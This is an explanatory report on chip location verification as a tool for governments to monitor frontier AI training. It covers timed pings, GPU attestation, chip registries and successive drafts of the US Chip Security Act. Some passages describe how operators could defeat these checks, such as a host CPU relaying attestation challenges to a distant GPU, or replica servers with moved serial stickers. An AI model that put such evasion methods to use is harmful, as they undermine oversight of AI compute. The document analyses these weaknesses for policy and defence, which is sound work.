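# Chip location verification as a way for governments to see frontier AI training in real time

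## What chip location verification is and what a government would use it for

Chip location verification is a way to check from a distance roughly where an AI chip is, without relying on its owner's claims. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the time the reply takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. The method grew out of American efforts to keep advanced chips from reaching China. By November 2026 Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of tracking exported chips, to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use its monitoring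 service, Fleet Intelligence, to show where each chip is, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

The same method could also matter to a government worried that somebody, perhaps inside its own borders, is training a dangerous AI model. Its officials would need to answer five questions.

1. Which large groups of AI chips exist?
2. Where are they?
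3. Are they running?
4. What are they running?
5. For whom are they running it?

Location verification gives direct evidence only of where the chips are. It helps answer other questions to the extent that a government can combine it with other records, such as a list of who bought which chips or readings of how much power they draw.

The chips are accelerators, which are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic that AI training and use require. A cluster is a large number of accelerators joined by fast links to work on one job. Training a model means running data through it repeatedly, slightly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, each time. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described large-scale training as the work of hundreds or thousands of accelerators over weeks or months. A frontier training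 run, the training of one of the most capable models, now takes tens of thousands or more. Governments look to chips because this many accelerators are hard to copy or hide, unlike code and data.

Attestation is a statement that a device signs with a key held inside it to prove which device it is and that it runs particular firmware (the low-level software that controls how a device starts and works). It helps to establish which chip is replying. A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place that exchanges timed messages with a chip, which helps to establish the chip's maximum distance from the server. Telemetry is the set of measurements a machine reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and how busy it is. It helps to establish whether the chip is doing any work.

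### Why the idea came from export control

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced accelerators to China on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces those controls, therefore has to find out whether a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, stays there. Diversion is the transfer of a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow.

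Few chips go directly from designer to user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly to end customers, while others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and a scattered network of small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it plans a diversion. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may require access to its records, and perhaps site visits, in a country that has no agreement with the US on either. In the usual pattern, which Grunewald described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country, somebody relabels them and ships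 them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men over a scheme of this kind. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men used a company in Southeast Asia as a front, and that between 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer with false papers naming it as the end user. Prosecutors say a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They did not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identified it as Super Micro and the chips as Nvidia's H200 and B200.

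The defendants allegedly placed thousands of non-working replica servers where the front company claimed to be storing the real ones, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. They then reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing for the inspection by using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, Avellar and Grunewald add. Ting-Wei Sun, the alleged "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro is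 not a defendant.

An inspection that relies on stickers can only establish where the stickers are. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work. They also suggest a stronger test, switching a chip on and having it attest to its identity, which a replica cannot do. Checking remotely would have been difficult in this case because a chip can reply to a landmark server only once somebody has installed it and connected it to a network. The front company claimed to have the servers in storage, so a lack of replies would have been consistent with its story for as long as officials believed that so much expensive equipment was waiting in boxes.

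BIS had few people to send. In June 2025, weeks after the alleged spring shipments, it had 12 export control officers stationed abroad, according to Axios (2025). One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. Enforcement officers had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each, the bureau told Congress in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). By July 2026 the number of enforcement officials overseas had risen to 25. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, still described its enforcement resources of $122 million and 299 positions as "spread too thin", and asked for $301 million and 669 positions (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The whole bureau had $235 million for fiscal 2026 (Mondaq), less than half the value of the servers that the alleged scheme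 moved in a few weeks.

Most of these figures come from people arguing for a bigger budget, and Kessler also told Congress that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the administration's opponents describe a shortage too. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff and that BIS's routine work had slowed badly. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the most workable checks are those that private companies can help carry out and that do not need many more officials. Location verification fits that description well, because software can query thousands of chips in the time it takes an officer to reach one warehouse.

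The smuggling problem also shaped what the method is good at. An export official mostly wants to know whether a chip has left the countries where it is allowed, so identifying the country is often enough, and the answer is still useful weeks later. An official who fears a dangerous training run wants to know the same day which building the chips are in, and may well be looking for chips that never left the United States.

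### How the proposal developed

An older line of work began with training runs. Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify rules on large-scale training, such as a cap on the total computation that goes into a model. His precedent was nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have to tell whether centrifuges are making reactor fuel or bomb material. Under his proposal, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then take a random sample of chips and check that training according to the transcript would really have produced the saved snapshots. Location matters because a developer could evade these checks by hiding a second stock of chips, so governments also track chips through the supply chain. The scheme is meant to reveal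 whether a forbidden run took place in the past few months, which suits auditing but is slow for a government that wants to interrupt a run in progress.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, named export enforcement as an especially promising near-term use of mechanisms built into chips. It left policing training for later, when international agreements or new regulations might call for it. CNAS found that chips already had much of the necessary technology, but not in a form that would withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security.

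*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists five things a regulator could do with location verification. The regulator could confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden place. With a chip registry, a database of each chip's identity, owner and declared location, it could confirm that a chip is where its owner declared it to be. It could locate a chip with no prior idea of where to look. It could identify chips that behave suspiciously, because they have stopped reporting or appear to be in the middle of the Pacific. It could also detect that a chip has probably moved since its installation, because its reply times have changed.

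The link to training runs lies in locating chips without a prior address. A regulator able to do that, Brass and Aarne suggest, could spot large clusters active in one region, which might indicate training, and could make a ballpark estimate of the size of the model. The arithmetic behind such an estimate is short:

*C = N × p × u × t*

Here *C* is the total computation, *N* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each, *u* the fraction of that peak they reach and *t* the running time. Computation is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. Brass and Aarne mention an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, that required reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. A cluster of that size, running for 90 days at 40% of its peak, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Location checks could supply *N* if every chip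 took part, and repeated checks would put an upper limit on *t*. They cannot measure *u* or show that all the chips were working on the same job.

This is also the less mature part of the proposal. Brass and Aarne judge that checks to keep chips out of restricted countries are probably worth adding as soon as possible, but that a system serving all five uses, including the search for clusters, still has several unresolved problems. The version closest to adoption would therefore be the least useful in an emergency over a training run.

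### Location, use and control

Knowing where a chip is, knowing what it is doing and being able to stop it are three separate abilities, though arguments about these proposals tend to conflate them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a chip's location, verifying its workload and enforcing limits on its use as separate open problems, and classifies the last under security rather than verification.

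Knowing where a chip is reveals little about what it is being used for. Shavit points out that even officials who know the facilities cannot easily tell from outside whether the model in training is meant to help people or to commit crimes. The hardware is the same, and at most the code and data differ. An outsider who wants to know how the chips are used needs evidence from the job itself. CNAS proposes a protected area on the chip that would let the chip's user prove how much computation a run took, or which dataset went into it, without handing over the data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats location verification as a different mechanism from checks on how a cluster is wired together, which could include limits on how many accelerators can connect. Identifying the user also requires separate evidence. A registry can name a chip's owner,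 but the owner may be a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out accelerators, and the job may belong to any of its customers.

Control requires a further mechanism, such as what CNAS calls an operating license. The chip works only while it holds a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) explains that refusing a renewal could cut off a user's access to AI training. Brass and Aarne discuss "region locking", which would disable a chip, or slow its links to other chips, if nobody could verify its location.

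Neither timed location checks nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch, according to Transformer, but location verification and kill switches have become linked. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, the company said they contain no kill switches or backdoors. For Nvidia, fears of backdoors and fears of tracking both mean that foreign customers lose trust. Those customers have some reason to worry, because Brass and Aarne themselves present remote lockdown as something regulators might later do with location data, once chips support it.

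For now, location checks can only alert a government to a possible violation. Avellar and Grunewald describe the methods they survey as detection tools that need to be backed by investigators and penalties. A government that had only location data and wanted to stop a training run would have to order the operator to stop it or send people to the building.

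## Which chips the Chip Security Act would cover

The Chip Security Act would apply to data center AI chips that leave the United States. It would not require a developer training a model in Texas to give the government any information, however large the training run. For chips abroad, the Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead of a signal from the chip. The bill was originally stricter on most points, and many of the later changes affect what officials could see.

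Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on May 15, 2025, with three other Republicans and four Democrats. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text on March 26, 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticizes that text's main clauses. Huizenga revised the text again in a June 28 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that he wrote for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Congressional leaders had not released the final NDAA as of December 4, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The June amendment is therefore the best available guide to the coming law, though negotiators may have agreed on something different from what Huizenga proposed.

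| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits the recommendations in Commerce's report |
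| Accepted mechanisms | Any that "implement location verification" | Audits, company statements, pings or others that Commerce accepts | The same, and Commerce may vary them by region and company |
| Reports to the government | License holders report credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | Companies report whenever a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may include such a duty in its rule |
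| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require them | The same as in March |
| Chip registry | Optional | Optional | Optional |

### Products and movements

The bill identifies chips by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes under which BIS lists controlled goods. The House's original *Chip Security Act* covered 3A090, the main entry for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, the entry for computers that contain them. It also covered chips under 3A001.z and computers under 4A003.z, which are entries for products that BIS lists under another heading but that reach the same performance levels. Anything under a successor or substantially similar code was covered too. Covering whole computers matters because smugglers often move servers rather than loose chips, as the defendants in the Super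 Micro case allegedly did.

The June amendment keeps 3A090 and 4A090, adds a code for products with encryption, and extends to "functionally equivalent" items. It excludes central processing units, the network switches that route traffic between machines, and products neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Commerce would have to keep revising the definition so that it covered only data center products. The rule would not cover a cluster built from gaming cards, though such cards are poorly suited to frontier training because they lack the fast links between data center chips. Excluding switches gives up a possible clue, since a large order of them could help distinguish a cluster built for one big job from the same number of chips spread among small customers.

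The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip from the United States, reexports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The last case would cover a front company in Malaysia that resold its servers to another Malaysian firm. All three apply to any foreign country, so a shipment to Britain would be covered just as one to Malaysia would. On a plain reading, a chip already installed abroad when the rule took effect would be covered only if somebody later resold it or moved it across a border.

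No version of the Act covers chips that stay in the United States. The 2025 bill's list of triggers left them out, and the June amendment makes the exclusion explicit, with a clause that the law should not be read as directing Commerce to apply any of its requirements to covered products "in the United States". This leaves out a large share of the world's AI computing power, including the clusters that American officials could most easily inspect in person because they are under US jurisdiction. The US government would need a different law to get live information about domestic training runs.

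### What would count as verification

The original bill required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. It loosely defined a mechanism as something based on software, firmware or hardware, or as a physical security measure, and gave no examples. Huizenga's drafters had added examples by late August 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft for the previous year's defense bill, lists on-site audits, company certifications, pings to a landmark server and "various other mechanisms" that Commerce finds reliable. The committee's text and the June amendment keep these options.

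The later texts call the company certification an "attestation". Here the word means a company's periodic confirmation that it can account for all its chips, not the signed statement a chip produces about itself. The June amendment allows attestations from companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and other entities that Commerce considers reliable. The American company has to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company running its own data center in Norway could probably meet this condition, in which case its chips would never have to respond to a landmark server.

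Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose the verification method. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, presents the options as letting companies choose the method that suits them. Rehman reads them as leaving the choice to Commerce. The June amendment supports Rehman's reading, because it lets Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties according to the risk of diversion. Commerce could require pings in countries that smugglers favor and accept paperwork elsewhere, or it could accept paperwork everywhere.

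Audits and company statements must be "periodic", but the amendment sets no interval and does not require unannounced visits. Rehman considers the lack of surprise visits a basic mistake, because a warehouse owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors come. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to prepare their replicas. The clause would still allow Commerce to require surprise visits in its regulations.

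Pings would be more useful, though the amendment leaves their frequency open too. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the ping option as requiring a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. A chip that signaled only then could work on a training run for weeks without reporting its location again. Regular pings would fix that, but somebody would still have to send the results to the government, and the amendment does not require companies to send them to BIS routinely.

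Suppose officials feared a dangerous training run at one of three clusters. The act would give them no information about the first, in Texas. For the second, which an American cloud company operates in Norway, they might have the company's latest statement that no chips were missing. For the third, which a local neocloud owns in Malaysia, they might have recent pings, but only if Commerce had chosen pings for Malaysia and arranged to see the results.

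The act's geographical scope has also narrowed. The 2025 bill was concerned with any location other than the one on the license application. Since March 2026, the bill would only require the mechanism to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines that as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce adds. If an owner moved 5,000 chips from a declared data center to an undeclared one in the same country, that might violate the license, but a mechanism that failed to detect the move could still satisfy the act.

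### When the government would hear of a problem

The 2025 bill required a company with an export license to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. If a chip stopped responding, the company could argue that it had no such information and so had nothing to report.

The committee's text, by contrast, would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering. Companies would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding. For early warning, this was the most valuable change between the two versions, and it made the committee's text stricter than the original in one important respect. However, Commerce would have to give companies "reasonable time" to check or repair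 the mechanism before reporting. That is sensible when a network card breaks, but a training run could continue in the meantime.

The June amendment made reporting optional. In the committee's version, the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, while under the amendment it "may include" one. If the amendment's wording survives, Commerce could require security mechanisms on every exported chip without requiring anyone to report when they fail.

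Every version of the bill would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of an exported chip by whatever means it considers appropriate, and keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. In an emergency, this chip registry could show which large groups of exported chips exist and who owns them better than scattered pings could. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand the necessary information only from license holders, but the June amendment extends this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding a chip bound for a foreign country.

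Yet no version requires Commerce to keep the record. The August 2025 draft still contained a bracketed question from one of its drafters: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Rehman argues that the registry should be mandatory, partly because a future AI treaty would need one.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for Congress. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's text would create enough extra work at BIS for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, costing about $240,000 each per year and $12 million in total through 2031. They would finalize regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports, but CBO did not budget for anyone to watch incoming location data.

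### Workloads, kill switches and later rules

The original bill would also have required Commerce to study mechanisms beyond location verification within a year of enactment. These included "workload verification methods", which check what kind of job a chip is running, and ways to change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illicitly, which could include disabling it. Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanisms it found appropriate.

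Both items had disappeared by the August 2025 draft, and neither is in the June amendment. Commerce could still examine them, because the amendment lets it consider any other method of preventing unauthorized use. But the bill has lost its only provision specifically about what the chips were computing. The study would also come later, two years after enactment, and Commerce would no longer have to act on its findings.

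The drafters of the June amendment replaced the study of disabling chips with a clause saying that nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area. The clause also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This responds to critics such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which warned in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that tracking features could make chips less secure.

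This wording prevents anyone from reading the act as an order to install kill switches, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring them, and the amendment leaves the department's other export control powers intact. A foreign customer worried about remote shutdown might want a firmer promise.

Another clause applies the same rule to location checks that require physical changes to hardware. Commerce would have to rely mainly on what existing chips can do with new software or firmware. This makes quick adoption easier but postpones the stronger protections that CNAS thought necessary.

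If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report on possible mechanisms, until late September to propose regulations, and until December to issue the final rule and bring in the basic requirement. The study of better mechanisms would be due in December 2028, and any resulting requirement could take until December 2030. Rehman objects that transformative AI may arrive before some of these deadlines, and wants the public to press Commerce to act sooner. Commerce could do so, because the dates are upper limits. However, the June amendment also allows it to waive any requirement after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it finds that the requirement places an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicts with national security, and leaves a problem with rival foreign chips that other export controls have not solved.

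### Whether chipmakers could comply

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, later told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had worked through the technical questions with him and said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

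Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of those conversations, but other evidence supports him. Dorsey notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, precisely enough to identify a country and without changing the hardware, and that Nvidia already offered customers an optional location service. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds also suggests that location checks are feasible, since the company probably wouldn't impose them on its own customers if it thought otherwise.

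The trade group's objection that the technology is "untested" is harder to dismiss. A demonstration on cooperative machines does not show how a system would perform across many chips when some of their owners are trying to defeat it. The objection has some force against the 2025 text, which gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every exported chip, but much less against a text that accepts audits and company statements, neither of which is new. The sponsors answered much of the industry's complaint by making the bill easier to comply with, but they also gave up the guarantee of a live signal.

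Foster appears to see the bill as a first step. He plans to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. Like the operating licenses CNAS described, this would go well beyond the Chip Security Act.

### Progress through Congress

The bill moved slowly until the Super Micro indictment gave it new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a statement from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. In July, senators were preparing to add it and two other export control bills to their version of the NDAA. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing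 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Faisal writes. Scott had not previously signaled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so inclusion in the final text would make enactment very likely. Negotiators can still remove provisions before then. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have another measure on chip exports, the Gain AI Act, removed.

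Later that day Scott's committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in a televised hearing. Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May, Dorsey had criticized him for maintaining that there was no evidence of chips evading the controls. Huang's testimony removes the argument that the bill addresses a problem nobody has shown to exist, but it doesn't affect which mechanism Commerce should choose. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants any chip that leaves the United States to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Her description fairly reflects the bill's scope, since it leaves out chips that stay in the United States and what any chip is doing.

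The companion bills deal with other parts of the chip trade. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt matching controls.

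### Chips used from abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without smuggling chips by renting time on chips in a data center in another country and sending its code and data over the internet. The chips pass every location check because they stay where their owner declared them to be, but the company using them may be one that the export controls were meant to exclude.

The Chip Security Act barely addresses remote access to chips. The June amendment requires Commerce's initial study to look for mechanisms that could reveal whether someone has illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows the study covers only diversion. The AI Overwatch Act contains language aimed at Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips, and Senator Dave McCormick supported that language, according to Faisal. To enforce such a restriction, officials would need to know who had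 rented the chips, and would depend largely on cloud companies' customer records to find out.

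## Proving which chip is answering

A timed reply limits how far its sender can be from a landmark server, but it doesn't identify the sender. Suppose a company tells officials that it keeps 5,000 accelerators in a data center in Kuala Lumpur, but the accelerators are in Shenzhen. Any ordinary computer in the Kuala Lumpur building could reply to a nearby landmark server within a few milliseconds, and the officials would learn only where that computer was.

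Most delay-based schemes have two parts, as the IAPS report explains. One turns reply times into distances, and the other uses cryptography to prove that the replies come from the right device.

If the chip calculates its own position, the landmark server also has to prove its identity to the chip. Scott Best of the chip technology company Rambus gave an example in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A chip could estimate its location by timing replies from Google's servers, but the owner of a private data center could set up machines that use those servers' addresses. The chip would then calculate that it was five milliseconds from a Google server when it was not.

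### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs messages with a private key that never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Knowing the public key does not help anyone forge a signature.

Nvidia has published only part of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). The process has five steps.

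1. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique, permanent key in fuses on the chip. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. This prevents the owner from copying or changing the chip's identity with software. The key is "very small and difficult to remove", James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The verifier, the software that checks the evidence, follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. It uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the one on the server. This rules out a counterfeit chip, or a laptop, with a homemade key.
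3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip has to include it in the signed reply. Intel (2026), which runs a service that attests Nvidia GPUs, lists a matching nonce among the results it returns. This stops an owner from recording a valid reply, moving the chip and sending the old reply again.
4. The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurements, which are short digital digests of its firmware and settings. It signs with a key derived from both its fused secret and its firmware measurements. Anyone who altered the report on its way to the verifier would invalidate the signature.
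5. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver. This exposes a genuine chip that is running modified firmware.

A genuine, working GPU can also fail attestation. Nvidia warns that technicians can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements that attestation checks. With certain driver versions, the repaired GPU may then fail. Officials should treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of tampering.

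The process also depends on Nvidia's servers. If Nvidia's verification service is unavailable, Intel's service normally returns an error. Intel offers a version of its service that checks the evidence locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. One request to Intel can cover at most eight GPUs, so checking a cluster of 100,000 would take 12,500 requests. Software could handle that many, but Nvidia may slow down requests from users who have not registered for an access key. A government that might need to check a large cluster at short notice would benefit from arranging access in advance.

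### The host processor

A GPU generally cannot run this exchange by itself. It sits in a server with a host processor, a general-purpose CPU that gives the GPU its work and connects it to the network. According to an anonymous follow-up to the IAPS report, the CPU has to receive the challenge, pass it to the GPU, collect the signed report and send it back.

The CPU should only relay signed messages. It cannot forge the GPU's signature without the GPU's private key, which it does not have, but its operator controls almost everything else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that a host with administrator privileges can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's own activity counters.

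The host also creates a problem for timing. Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur challenges a server in the same city. The CPU acknowledges the challenge after two milliseconds, and the GPU's signed report follows half a second later. The quick acknowledgment shows that the CPU is nearby, but the CPU could have forwarded the nonce to a GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, and returned that GPU's report. The round trip through optical fiber takes only about 25 milliseconds, well within the half second. Attestation would still succeed, because the GPU in Shenzhen is genuine and its firmware is intact.

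The landmark server can close most of this gap by timing the GPU's signature instead of the CPU's acknowledgment. The measured time then includes the time the GPU takes to produce its report, and every millisecond of uncertainty about that step adds 100 kilometers to the GPU's possible distance. A location check therefore needs signing to be quick, or at least very consistent. Nvidia had less reason to want speed or consistency here, since it describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup.

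Another approach is to attest the host as well. Nvidia built GPU attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from the server's owner. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this requires an Intel or AMD CPU with matching security features. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together. This would make it harder for an owner to install software that secretly forwards challenges. It would still be possible, because researchers have found security flaws in both Intel's and AMD's CPU protections. Gu and colleagues note that breaking into the CPU's protected environment also undermines the GPU's protection.

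Packaging the CPU and GPU close together may also help, because locating one would roughly locate the other, provided the verifier can confirm that they belong to the same unit. Nvidia already sells a combined CPU and GPU system, Grace-Blackwell.

### Which chips support attestation

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept it in Blackwell. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation process for a single GPU as identical in both generations. Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. However, Nvidia states that the service can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation but can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

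| Nvidia generation | Supports attestation | Fleet Intelligence monitors it | Fleet Intelligence attests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hopper (such as V100) | No | No | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper GPUs, but this seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, since Intel's service can attest them. The gap matters because Hopper chips are still worth smuggling. Fortune identified two models in the Super Micro case, the B200 and the H200, and Fleet Intelligence could attest only the B200.

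Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity checks daily or on demand, and officials in an emergency would want the on-demand version.

All of this applies only to Nvidia's accelerators. To identify chips from AMD, Google or Amazon, a government would need keys, certificates and reference values from each company, and would have to establish what each product can sign. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* lists the variety of accelerators and the lack of standard ways to measure them among the obstacles to monitoring at scale. Google and Amazon also run many of their own accelerators in their own data centers, so the company confirming a chip's identity could be the same company that officials were investigating.

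### What a chip registry adds

Attestation can establish that a reply came from a particular GPU, but officials also need to know who is supposed to have that GPU and where it should be. A chip registry would provide this and could also record earlier owners. Intel's attestation results already include a unique identifier for each GPU, which officials could look up in a registry.

Suppose a distributor sells a GPU to a firm in Kuala Lumpur, and the firm declares that it will install the chip in a data center in Johor, southern Malaysia. Six months later, the GPU replies to a challenge through a different company's account. Attestation succeeds because the chip is genuine and its firmware is unmodified, and the reply time may also be consistent with Johor. Officials would need the registry to see that someone other than the buyer now controls the GPU. The buyer may have resold it legally and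 forgotten to update the record, or it may be a shell company that buys chips for smugglers. Officials could ask for the transfer papers while the firm still existed.

A registry would also tell officials how many replies to expect. If a data center has 5,000 registered GPUs and 4,000 reply, they know 1,000 are unaccounted for. Without the registry, they would see 4,000 working GPUs.

Mobile networks already use registers to block stolen phones, which the IAPS report gives as an everyday example of remote attestation. Every phone has a unique identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on the register. This is effective because a phone is of little use without a network. A cluster of AI chips can train a model without ever contacting a landmark server, so a chip registry would need some other means of enforcement.

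The registry should record each chip's cryptographic identity as well as its printed serial number. Anyone who has seen a serial number can print it on another label, or move the label itself, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Someone who copies a chip's signed reply cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will contain a different nonce.

### Identifying a chip by its physical quirks

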